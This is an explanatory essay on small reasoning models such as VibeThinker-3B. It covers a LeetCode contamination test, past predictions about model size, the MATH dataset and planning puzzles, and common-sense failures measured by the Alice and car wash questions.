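The 128 submissions cover only 32 different problems. In one contest LeetCode accepted 12 of 16 programs, and seven of the 13 other models in the comparison had the same result there. This suggests that VibeThinker-3B failed one hard problem on all four attempts. If so, it solved 31 of the 32 problems at least once. One problem is worth 3.1 points, and the standard error of the overall score is about three points. VibeThinker-3B finished one submission ahead of GPT-5.2 and one behind Gemini 3 Flash, and these differences are too small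 to show which model is better.

The test rules out the simplest kinds of benchmark effect. The base model dates from 2024, so it could not have seen the problems in pre-training. LeetCode's hidden tests make lucky guesses and lenient marking unlikely. The test is also evidence against the suspicion that VibeThinker-3B merely learned the answers to AIME and LiveCodeBench.

It does not rule out familiarity with the type of problem. Contest problems reuse a fairly small set of techniques, and the model's training concentrated on them. Sina Weibo published the model on 15 June, two weeks after the last contest, so its own account is the only evidence that none of the problems, or discussions of them, reached the later stages of training. Such leakage seems unlikely for most of the 32, but a test on contests held after the model's release would settle the question.

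VibeThinker-3B beat Claude Opus 4.6, which had 111 accepted submissions, and GLM-5, which had 98, on the LeetCode test. Yet GLM-5 is 16 points ahead on the harder contest problems of OJBench. The LeetCode result supports the claim that a 3B model can solve new contest problems of ordinary difficulty very reliably, but it is not evidence about harder problems, longer projects or other kinds of reasoning.

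### A clean test of a small model

A clean test would use a model whose weights were public before the problems appeared. Open-weight models suit this better than commercial services, which a company can update between the contest and the test. The problems should come from several contests, including less famous ones such as HMMT, and from at least one field in which the developers did not train the model intensively.

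Smaller differences between models take more problems to detect. Distinguishing a model that scores 90% from one that scores 93% would take about 800 problems if the two models' errors were unrelated. It would take fewer in practice because models tend to fail on the same hard problems. The answer-only contests on MathArena had 130 problems in 2025, enough to show a gap of ten points but not of three. Versions of the problems with new numbers could make up some of the shortfall, provided that testers report those results separately.

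All models should get the same limit on answer length and at least ten attempts per problem, and each should get the prompt that suits it best. MathArena's marking procedure is worth copying. A program and a language model mark each answer independently, and a person reviews every case where they disagree.

To find out how much RL contributed, the developers would also have to release the model as it was before and after each training stage, which Sina Weibo has not done for VibeThinker-3B. They would need a control, a copy of the model trained with the same RL but random rewards. The difference between the scores of the real run and the control on new problems would be the part of the gain that depended on correct rewards.

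Anyone with a graphics card could soon do the first part of this test, since VibeThinker-3B came out in June 2026 and the next AIME takes place in February 2027.

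## Were the predictions about size and reasoning right?

The best-known estimates of how large a model must be to reason were wrong about small models, but mostly right about the training method behind them. In 2021 and 2022, researchers were studying models trained to predict text, with little or no training on worked solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) changed the training method, so its results can refute the claim that language models can't reason through many steps however they are trained, but not claims about pre-training alone.

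### The threshold at 100 billion parameters

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that language models solved more word problems when the prompt showed them how to write out intermediate steps. They put eight worked examples before each question and compared the results with those from a prompt whose examples gave only the answers. They tested five families of models, from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models.

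The examples helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Even a toy task, joining the last letters of a person's first and last names, needed a model of about that size, although the examples in the prompt showed the whole procedure.

The team measured the effect of prompting and did not fine-tune any model. It suggested that further research could look for ways to induce reasoning in smaller models, and left open whether a model that writes such steps is really reasoning.

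*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), a second paper with the same lead author, collected many such thresholds. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. In its list, chain-of-thought prompting starts to help with word problems at 68 billion parameters. For models fine-tuned to write out the steps of eight-digit additions, the steps helped from 40 million parameters upward. Addition is much easier than a word problem, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the second is 1,700 times smaller, an early sign that training a model to write out steps could greatly lower the threshold.

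Wei, Tay and colleagues expected the model size needed for an ability to fall, writing that better data, new architectures or improved training might give smaller models the same abilities. They already had examples. One team had found that fine-tuning on written instructions helped only models with at least 68 billion parameters, but another soon got similar behaviour from an 11B model. Google's 62B PaLM model also did better than chance on 14 tasks where the 175B GPT-3 did not.

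The 2022 measurement is still valid, but the threshold was not a minimum size for reasoning. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model solves about 22% of the problems on AIME 2025, an exam held after the model's release. Distillation lowered the threshold in this case, and RL contributed indirectly because the teacher model was trained with it.

Some of the original jump may also have come from how answers were scored. On a ten-step problem where only the final answer counts, raising the success rate per step from 60% to 95% raises the score from 0.6% to 60%, so steady progress on single steps can look like a sudden new ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues found something similar in six tasks, where the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with size while their accuracy stayed near chance. They thought scoring did not fully explain the jumps, because abilities also appeared suddenly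 on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists several tasks that show a jump even with partial credit, including transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

Size has mattered most for knowledge. Wei, Tay and colleagues thought it reasonable that a model answering questions without a search engine would need enough parameters to store the facts. Their specific threshold no longer holds. In 2022, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, but today's small models do well on a harder version of it. Small models still trail larger ones most on tests that depend on specialist knowledge, as one would expect if models need parameters to store facts.

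### MATH and its forecasters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced the MATH problems and reported that the best model tested solved 6.9% of them. Size seemed to make little difference. The best model was a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, solved 5.2%. The researchers calculated that if the trend with size continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%.

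The GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce that figure. The score rose from 5.4% at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9% at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, the 33 more points needed to reach 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or about 10^35 parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the largest models of known size, has about 3 × 10^12 parameters.

Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that bigger versions of the same models would not solve MATH in the foreseeable future and that the field would probably need new algorithms. They did not say that language models could never solve it. In their experiments, extra pre-training on mathematics exercises let a 0.1-billion-parameter model match a fine-tuned model 130 times larger, so size was not the only factor. They also found that models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, as small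 models later did in the prompting experiments.

One of the researchers, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, then commissioned forecasts of the best MATH score any system would reach by 30 June of each of the next four years. Professional forecasters made these predictions on the platform Hypermind in August 2021.

| Date | Forecast | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
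| June 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% |

The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva (a language model, not the problem set of the same name) and was published on the day the first forecast fell due. It was within two points of the forecasters' figure for 2025, three years early. Steinhardt had found that figure surprisingly high. He had also paid a separate group of experienced forecasters to predict the score for 2026, and they had given only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50%.

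Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributed part of the next 18 to 19 points to GPT-4 itself, which was probably larger and better trained than its predecessors. OpenAI had also fine-tuned it on its own step-by-step solutions, keeping only those that reached the right answer. OpenAI meant this to standardise the format, but Steinhardt suspects that it raised accuracy, because a similar technique had lifted another model's GSM8K score from 74% to 82%. Training a model on its own successful attempts is close to what RL does, and in 2024 OpenAI's o1, which had large-scale RL, reached 94.8% on MATH. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), which closed at the start of 2025, resolved at the same figure.

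Hendrycks and colleagues were right that progress would need more than size. Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens of mathematical text, and later gains came from better training on worked solutions and then from RL. But they could not foresee how soon such methods would arrive; the first big jump took 15 months.

The best evidence that Hendrycks and colleagues' trend line reflected the training method comes from comparing models of the same size. DeepSeek's distilled model has 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the GPT-2 model, and solves 82.8% of a 500-problem sample of MATH. Leaked problems probably inflate that score, but VibeThinker-3B solves nearly all the problems on the 2026 AIME, and Hendrycks and colleagues put AIME problems at the hardest of their five levels.

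Forecasters did better once they had seen the Minerva result. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a forecast for the following June, and the actual score fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, slightly below his central estimate. At about the same time, 169 field experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) took part in a tournament that included questions on the MATH test and the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes.

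| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score actually reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI gold at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' early predictions for MATH were even less accurate. According to Steinhardt, they gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, because they had overlooked Minerva. Small models achieved the Olympiad result in 2026 with Nemotron-Cascade 2.

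### Puzzles that grow

The critics' strongest recent case concerns planning, finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting position to a goal. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has argued for years that language models' written reasoning is less than it seems. Gary Marcus, a scientist and long-standing critic of language models, writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Kambhampati's papers show that the steps a model writes don't always match what it does, and that steps that look correct can end in a wrong answer. Kambhampati may also have been the first to show that o1 broke down on planning problems.

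Kambhampati's conclusion is milder than Marcus's. In a message that Marcus quotes, Kambhampati writes that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer". He thinks reasoning models learn to approximate an algorithm's steps over longer and longer outputs. If so, better training should increase the length at which they fail, and so far it has. Even the Apple researchers who made the best-known case against reasoning models cite two studies in which o1 did much better than earlier models on puzzles and decision tasks.

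*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces change places along a line. In River Crossing, the player ferries pairs of people across in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacked blocks. A program checked every move. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one small model, DeepSeek's distilled 32B. Most experiments used 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens of output.

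Shojaee and colleagues compared two of the models with versions that answer without long reasoning, giving both the same amount of computation. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. The reasoning models led on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. Near the size where that happened, the reasoning models also wrote less, although they were far from the output limit. They concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning. The reasoning models had already been trained with RL, so this conclusion can't be dismissed as applying only to pre-training.

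Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a note written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus. His most damaging point is that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the scores for these sizes are meaningless, because the Apple team had counted every answer as a failure. He also points out that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, while the checking program accepted any valid solution.

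His argument about the Tower of Hanoi is weaker. A tower of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, and Lawsen counts about ten tokens per move. The last column of the table below assumes that a model has a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the other moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
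| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically 0 |

A limit of 64,000 tokens rules out 13 discs or more. In the first version of his note, Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would have put the limit at six or seven discs, where the collapse happened. Readers corrected him, and the limit no longer explains the collapse. He now argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That fits the shorter outputs the Apple team saw, but one quotation doesn't show how often this happens.

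Occasional errors don't explain the collapse either. By Marcus's reading of the results, Claude solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never. Eight discs take about twice as many moves, so a constant error rate would have given a success rate of up to 64%. Either the model did not write out the full list of moves or it made errors more often as the list grew, and the published scores don't show which.

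Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, rather than list the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always got it right in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise with many copies online, so a model can recall it. The test therefore shows that models know the method, but not that they could have worked it out themselves or could carry it out move by move.

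The main disagreement is about how much that last ability matters. Marcus concedes that many people also fail at eight discs, but he argues that computers exist to do long, tedious work reliably and that a language model is no substitute for a conventional algorithm. This is a fair point about reliability, though a model can get around the problem by writing and running a program. The puzzles now look like weak evidence that language models can't reason at length. A month after the Apple paper, AI systems earned gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that take many dependent steps. Readers of Marcus's article also reported that newer models solved eight and nine discs, although nobody checked those runs systematically.

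Marcus makes a broader argument too, which he traces back to his own work in 1998. Neural networks generalise within the range of data they have trained on, he argues, and tend to break down outside it. The puzzle experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues agrees with him, since RL did not teach their small model a method missing from its earlier training. The weak point of the argument is that nobody can say exactly where a model's training range ends. When a model solves a new contest problem, a critic can always reply that the problem was similar to old ones, and the claim then stops predicting anything. (Marcus's forecasts about common sense are a separate matter.)

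*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), has a similar difficulty. It classes some failures as fundamental, meaning built into the architecture, including weak working memory, the ability to hold and update information over a short time. But it traces these failures partly to attention spreading thinly over complex tasks and partly to training on next-token prediction, and only the attention problem belongs to the architecture. RL already changes what a model is trained to do, so failures caused by next-token training may not last.

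### What forecasters can learn

A size threshold found with one training method is better read as an upper limit on the size an ability needs, because a better method might work with a smaller model. The same goes for a trend line based on size. The forecast of 10^35 parameters extended the effect of size while holding data, prompting and training fixed, but those changed. Extending a trend over time works better because it includes the improvements that people keep making. In the forecasting tournament, a simple program that extended current trends beat the typical individual forecaster across the 38 questions resolved so far, though many of those concerned things that change slowly.

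Abilities have also passed to small models faster since distillation became common.

| Result | Large model | Small model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% on MATH | Minerva, June 2022 | DeepSeek's 7B mathematics model, early 2024 | Under 2 years |
| About 73% on AIME 2024 | o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek's distilled 32B model, January 2025 | 4 months |
| About 74% on the latest AIME | o1, September 2024 | VibeThinker-1.5B, November 2025 | 14 months |

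The four-month gap probably understates the real one, because the 32B model's base may have been trained on some AIME 2024 problems. The pattern still makes sense, because the first team to reach a result has to work out how, while later teams can distil the first team's model. Distillation works best where a program can check the answers, so small models will probably match larger models' results in mathematics and contest programming within a year or so, and take longer on long, open-ended work.

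Predictions are also easier to judge if they state beforehand what would count as being wrong. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay on the models of early 2025, describes a sliding-tile puzzle on a three-by-three board. Claude 3.7 made pieces vanish and reappear, and several other models moved pieces diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution minimal, while a solver found one with 15. Yet when the writer first asked Claude how to approach such puzzles in general, it wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move solution. The writer believes that models would easily learn these tasks with training, and therefore says in advance that later success on them would not change the conclusion. That is consistent, since the claim is about tasks the models weren't trained on, but nobody can score the claim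 without some other test that would change the writer's mind.

Even people who follow the field closely have continued to underestimate AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January 2026. By early March, the forecast for the length of software task that AI could complete half the time already looked too low. The author had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months, the author thought that prediction had failed too, but decided on a closer look that the case was ambiguous.

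## Do small reasoning models still make common-sense mistakes?

Small reasoning models still get everyday questions wrong that most people answer correctly, even when they score highly in mathematics. The best of them do about as well on such questions as some much larger models, but not as well as the strongest large models. The evidence comes mostly from small models released between January 2025 and early 2026. The main studies did not include VibeThinker-3B or the other small models of late 2026.

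### Alice's brother

Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is 7, because Alice is also his sister. A research team published the question in May 2024, and *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported that even GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models, failed on it.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in the question and asked each version at least 30 times in a later version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*. GPT-4's success rate varied from almost 0% to almost 100% with the numbers, although the reasoning was identical. They also asked simpler questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are. Models that had failed the original question did well on these, so they could follow the family relations and add. The researchers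 consider the original question easy for adults and arguably for children, but they did not measure how well people do on it.

The original question had been public for some time when reasoning models appeared, so the team tested the reasoning models on newer versions. One version replaces the brothers and sisters with male and female friends. The table compares scores on this version with scores on mathematics tests.

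| Model | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 32 | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| Llama distilled from R1 | 70 | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| Llama distilled from R1 | 8 | 41.7% | 89.1% | 15.0% |
| Qwen distilled from R1 | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 10.7% |
| OpenThoughts3-7B | 7 | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
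| Qwen distilled from R1 | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek's distilled 32B model solves nearly three-quarters of AIME 2024 problems but almost never solves this puzzle. Its near-zero score suggests that it misreads the question the same way nearly every time.

The two Llama models differ mainly in size, because DeepSeek distilled both from R1, and the larger one scores more than three times as high. In the Qwen pair, however, the smaller model scores higher. Training can matter more than size. The s1.1 model comes from the same Qwen2.5 family as the failing 32B model and has the same number of parameters, but it beat R1 itself after its developers fine-tuned it on a small set of R1's worked solutions, without reinforcement learning (RL).

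Averaged over three versions of the puzzle, most 32B reasoning models scored between 30% and 60%, while the largest models without reasoning training stayed below 20%. Two proprietary reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, scored above 70%. Reasoning training helped a great deal, but it did not make the models dependable. Scores still varied widely when only the numbers in the puzzle changed, and this was as true of models trained with RL as of models trained only with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

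### The car wash question

In February 2026 a post on the social network Mastodon asked whether to walk or drive to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive. All four chat assistants in the post recommended walking.

The software company Opper then asked 53 models the question ten times each. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered correctly every time, while 33 never did. The small GPT-OSS-20B and the larger GPT-OSS-120B were each right once in ten attempts. Every Llama and Mistral model scored zero. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive.

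Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, show how the wrong answer arises. They measured the probability that seven open-weight models gave to "walk" and "drive" as the final answer, at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance is sensible. The table converts their measurements into odds.

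| Model | Coffee shop 10 m away | Car wash 10 m away | Distance at which "drive" becomes more likely for the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4,400 to 1 for walking | 134 to 1 for walking | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 450 to 1 for walking | 11 to 1 for walking | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99 to 1 for walking | 15 to 1 for walking | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 to 1 for walking | 8 to 1 for driving | 10 m |

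In Qwen3-32B, replacing the coffee shop with a car wash cuts the odds of the answer "walk" by a factor of 33. The purpose of the trip does affect the answer, but the short distance makes "walk" so likely that it stays far ahead. This preference weakens as the distance grows, and at about 2 km the answer changes to "drive". The distance should make no difference, because the car has to be at the car wash.

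GPT-OSS-120B gets the right answer by the same process. Its correction, a factor of about 20, is smaller than Qwen3-32B's, but it is enough because the model barely favours walking even for coffee.

This experiment shows a model's first inclination, because the researchers did not let the models write any reasoning. Reasoning does not always correct a wrong first inclination. In Opper's test, the models had to give reasons, and GPT-OSS-120B still chose walking nine times out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that one might need to drive the car into an automatic wash, but recommended walking anyway.

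The form of a model's reasoning affects its accuracy. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of several sets of instructions. With no instructions, it never answered correctly. Adding details about the car and where it was parked raised the score to 30%, and telling the model to set out the situation and the task before choosing an action raised it to 85%. The model evidently had the knowledge it needed but had to state the goal before using it.

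### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model can also answer "drive" because it favours the more cautious option in every such question. To detect this, Li and colleagues paired questions that have a hidden requirement with versions without it. For example, someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can walk.

Their larger test covers several kinds of requirements, such as an object that must be brought along, a shop that does not offer the service, or an office that is closed. They ran each of 14 models ten times on each question.

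| Model | Object must come along | All hidden requirements | Requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.1% | 90.9% | 77.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.3% | 93.5% | 73.3% |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | 78.3% | 92.3% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.6% | 84.0% | 78.2% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 54.4% | 78.3% | 78.2% |
| **Qwen3-14B** | 42.8% | 77.7% | 77.8% |
| **GPT-OSS-20B** | 41.7% | 75.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.7% | 70.6% | 87.2% |

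The small models are in bold. The smaller of the two GPT-OSS models did slightly better on hidden requirements. Among the Qwen3 models, more than doubling the size raised scores only on questions about objects that must come along. On those questions, the newer Qwen3.5-27B scored 24 points higher than the slightly larger Qwen3-32B, so newer training helped more than extra parameters. Qwen3.5-27B also beat GPT-5.4 on hidden requirements. The researchers told only Qwen3.5-27B to answer concisely, so the comparison is not perfectly even.

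The versions in this test differed in more than the requirement, so the team built 100 stricter pairs that differ by a word or two, such as "couch" and "lamp" in a question about carrying something. A model that always chose the cautious option would score 50%. Human raters averaged 93.3% and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 93.8%. Qwen3-32B, the only small model tested on these pairs, scored 82.6%, just above GPT-5.4's 80.5%. It usually noticed when a requirement applied, but in a quarter of the cases where the requirement did not apply, it acted as if it did, compared with a tenth for people. The human score is slightly inflated because the same ratings decided which pairs to keep.

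### SimpleBench and BrainBench

Broader tests of common sense focus on frontier models. SimpleBench has 213 six-option multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, including some trick questions, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. In 2024 the best models scored far below people, with o1-preview at 41.7%. By November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* gives 81.9% for Claude Fable and 83.7% for people. Claude Fable 5.1 has since reached 86.6%, above the human score, according to Tabbit, a site that collects benchmark results.

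The human figure comes from nine people who each answered 25 questions. With 225 answers, chance alone could move it by about five points either way, so the best models are now roughly level with people on this test. All of the model scores come from large proprietary models, so they don't show how well a 3B or 30B model would do.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tests physical and social common sense with 100 short questions in 20 categories. One asks whether to look up troubleshooting steps online or telephone the provider when the internet connection is down. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning scored highest, at 80.3%. Tang tested only Claude and GPT models, so there are no scores for open-weight models, and there is no formal human score.

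Longer reasoning raised the overall score by only about three points. It helped on questions about what people mean but hurt on others. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points on simple physics when it reasoned for longer, but each category has only five questions. Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 answers per model, which implies three runs, and the scores are consistent with three. With three runs, a 27-point loss would be four answers out of 15.

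### Does RL on mathematics change common sense?

The cleanest comparison comes from *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), in which Huan, Li and colleagues trained three copies of Qwen3-14B on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned through GRPO. The other two learned through SFT on solutions by a larger Qwen model, one from long reasoning and the other from short solutions. The researchers then tested all three on MC-TACO, which measures common sense about time, and on following instructions.

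| Version of Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | Common sense about time | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.0% | 67.7% | 69.2% |
| RL on mathematics | 55.7% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| SFT on long reasoning | 52.0% | 38.2% | 42.3% |
| SFT on short solutions | 16.0% | 66.1% | 41.4% |

RL raised the mathematics score by 43 points and the common-sense score by 6. Some of the 6 points may come only from tidier formatting, as most of the gains in Lyu's tests did. SFT on long reasoning, by contrast, lowered the common-sense score by 29 points. Part of that loss may also be due to formatting, because the SFT copy became much worse at following instructions.

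Developers of small models rely heavily on distillation, so for them the danger comes more from narrow SFT than from RL. They can avoid it by including broader data, as Sina Weibo did when it mixed general conversation and instruction following into the first SFT stage for VibeThinker-3B.

Results from other RL experiments are more mixed. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that models trained with RL on mathematics beat their base model on logic and school science questions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* describes the same mathematics training on Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

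The paper explains this with a model in which RL strengthens the strategies that solve mathematics problems, and the change carries over to similar questions. Performance then improves on tasks that need the same strategies and worsens on tasks that need different ones. After RL, Qwen3-14B used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. By this account, mathematics training could make the car wash mistake more likely if it strengthened the habit of calculating from whatever numbers a question contains. This is only a conjecture, and the one direct measurement, on MC-TACO, showed a small improvement.

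### What a survey of failures finds

Several of the persistent failures in the survey by Song and colleagues match the mistakes above. One is weak inhibitory control, or difficulty suppressing a habitual response when the situation calls for another, as when a model answers "walk" because the distance is short. Older information in a conversation also interferes with newer information far more in models than in people. Models also have trouble switching between rules and inferring a rule from a few examples.

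Other failures resemble human biases. The order of the options, a number given early in the prompt or a different wording of the same question can change a model's answer. The survey traces some of these biases to human writing in the training data and some to post-training on the judgements of human raters, who have their own biases.

Models' social reasoning has improved but remains fragile. Newer models, including the small reasoning model o1-mini, pass many standard tests of whether they can work out what another person believes, but small changes to a test's story can make them fail. Their moral judgements can change when someone rewords a question or asks it in another language. The survey also covers reasoning about the physical world, which models learn about mostly from descriptions rather than by acting in it.

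The survey appeared in February 2026 and draws largely on studies from 2023 to 2025, many of them about GPT-4 and its contemporaries. It is a good guide to where models tend to fail, but not to how often a small model from late 2026 fails.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Famous trick questions enter the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice question and answered almost every version of the original correctly, but its score dropped sharply when Nezhurina and colleagues gave it a very similar new question with both Alice and Bob in the family. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question. Its score on that question rose from almost zero to almost 100%, but it still did poorly on the new one. A small model's correct answer to a well-known puzzle is therefore almost no evidence of common sense. The car wash question has been public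 since February 2026, so a model that now answers "drive" may have seen it in training. But in Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still wrongly chose walking and 12 chose driving.

Many tests contain only questions that models are likely to fail. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a test called SaliTrap from 1,145 impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, each padded with distracting numbers. They kept questions that a strong reasoning model had failed and often reworded the ones it passed. None of the 12 models tested was small, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The low scores show that such questions exist, but not how often people would meet them. The models could often explain the impossibility when the researchers asked about it directly, without the task.

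Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how reliable frontier models now are on easy questions. Its starting questions were also ones that at least one strong model had missed, but the top five models still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% when it had to be right every time across groups of related questions. Nearly three-quarters of all wrong answers involved images rather than text alone. The 12 models in the main comparison are all proprietary.

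Some models answer the car wash question differently when asked again. Opper asked 53 models once, and 11 were right, but only five of those 11 were right in all ten later attempts. Perplexity's Sonar first gave the right answer, "drive", based on an argument about the emissions from growing food, then used the same argument to recommend walking in the ten later runs. GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right six times out of ten. A screenshot of one answer can therefore mislead readers about how reliable a model is.

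Human scores also depend on how researchers ask. In Opper's poll, only 71.5% of the public chose to drive to the car wash, and some respondents presumably answered without much thought. Li and colleagues' trained raters chose correctly in 96.5% of cases with a hidden requirement. A model that scores below careful raters may still do better than hurried members of the public, so a claim that models lack common sense that "any human" has should be checked against measured human scores.

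## Were the predictions about common sense right?

Critics of language models correctly predicted that each new generation would keep making mistakes most people avoid, but they were wrong about most of the specific questions they used as examples, which later models answered correctly. Nobody can yet judge their strongest claim, that no language model can acquire common sense, because they set no deadline and didn't say what would count as success.

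A critic who says language models lack common sense may mean only that one model gets one question wrong, which a transcript can show. A stronger claim is that later models of the same kind will keep failing such questions. The strongest is that no system built this way can succeed, whatever its size or training. Much of the argument since 2019 has been about whether failures in existing models are evidence that future ones will fail too.

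### A test of understanding

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" is the suitcase. Grammar doesn't settle the answer, and Levesque wanted questions that a program couldn't answer by counting which words occur together. He argued that a machine that reliably passed would almost certainly understand the questions, but he did not predict that language models would fail.

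At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of the questions correctly, not far above guessing. Three years later, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reached 90% on the original questions in *WinoGrande* (2019) by fine-tuning RoBERTa, which has about 355 million parameters, so one of the first systems to pass was a small open-weight model. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, came close to 90% in 2020 without fine-tuning. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counts that as meeting the challenge, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

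Levesque's inference failed, because GPT-3 passed his test and still made elementary mistakes elsewhere. The WinoGrande team, which included the computer scientist Yejin Choi, had suspected that models were exploiting accidental word patterns. They collected about 44,000 new questions and filtered out many that could be answered from such patterns. The best existing methods scored between 59% and 79%, and people scored 94%. Choi later argued in a TED talk that language models alone were unreliable on common sense. These statements were accurate about the models of the time but did not establish any limit on later ones.

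### From examples to a verdict on the method

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, have made the most sustained case that common sense is hard for AI. In 2015 they concluded that no existing technique would be enough to solve the problem and that a solution would probably need new ones. In their book *Rebooting AI* (2019), they called for machines with "common sense, cognitive models, and powerful tools for reasoning".

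Marcus then tested particular models. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2 sentences to continue, and it gave 24 as the total number of cookies when one was put on each of four plates. He concluded that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. Later that year he and Davis tested GPT-3, and in one of its continuations a character died after drinking cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it.

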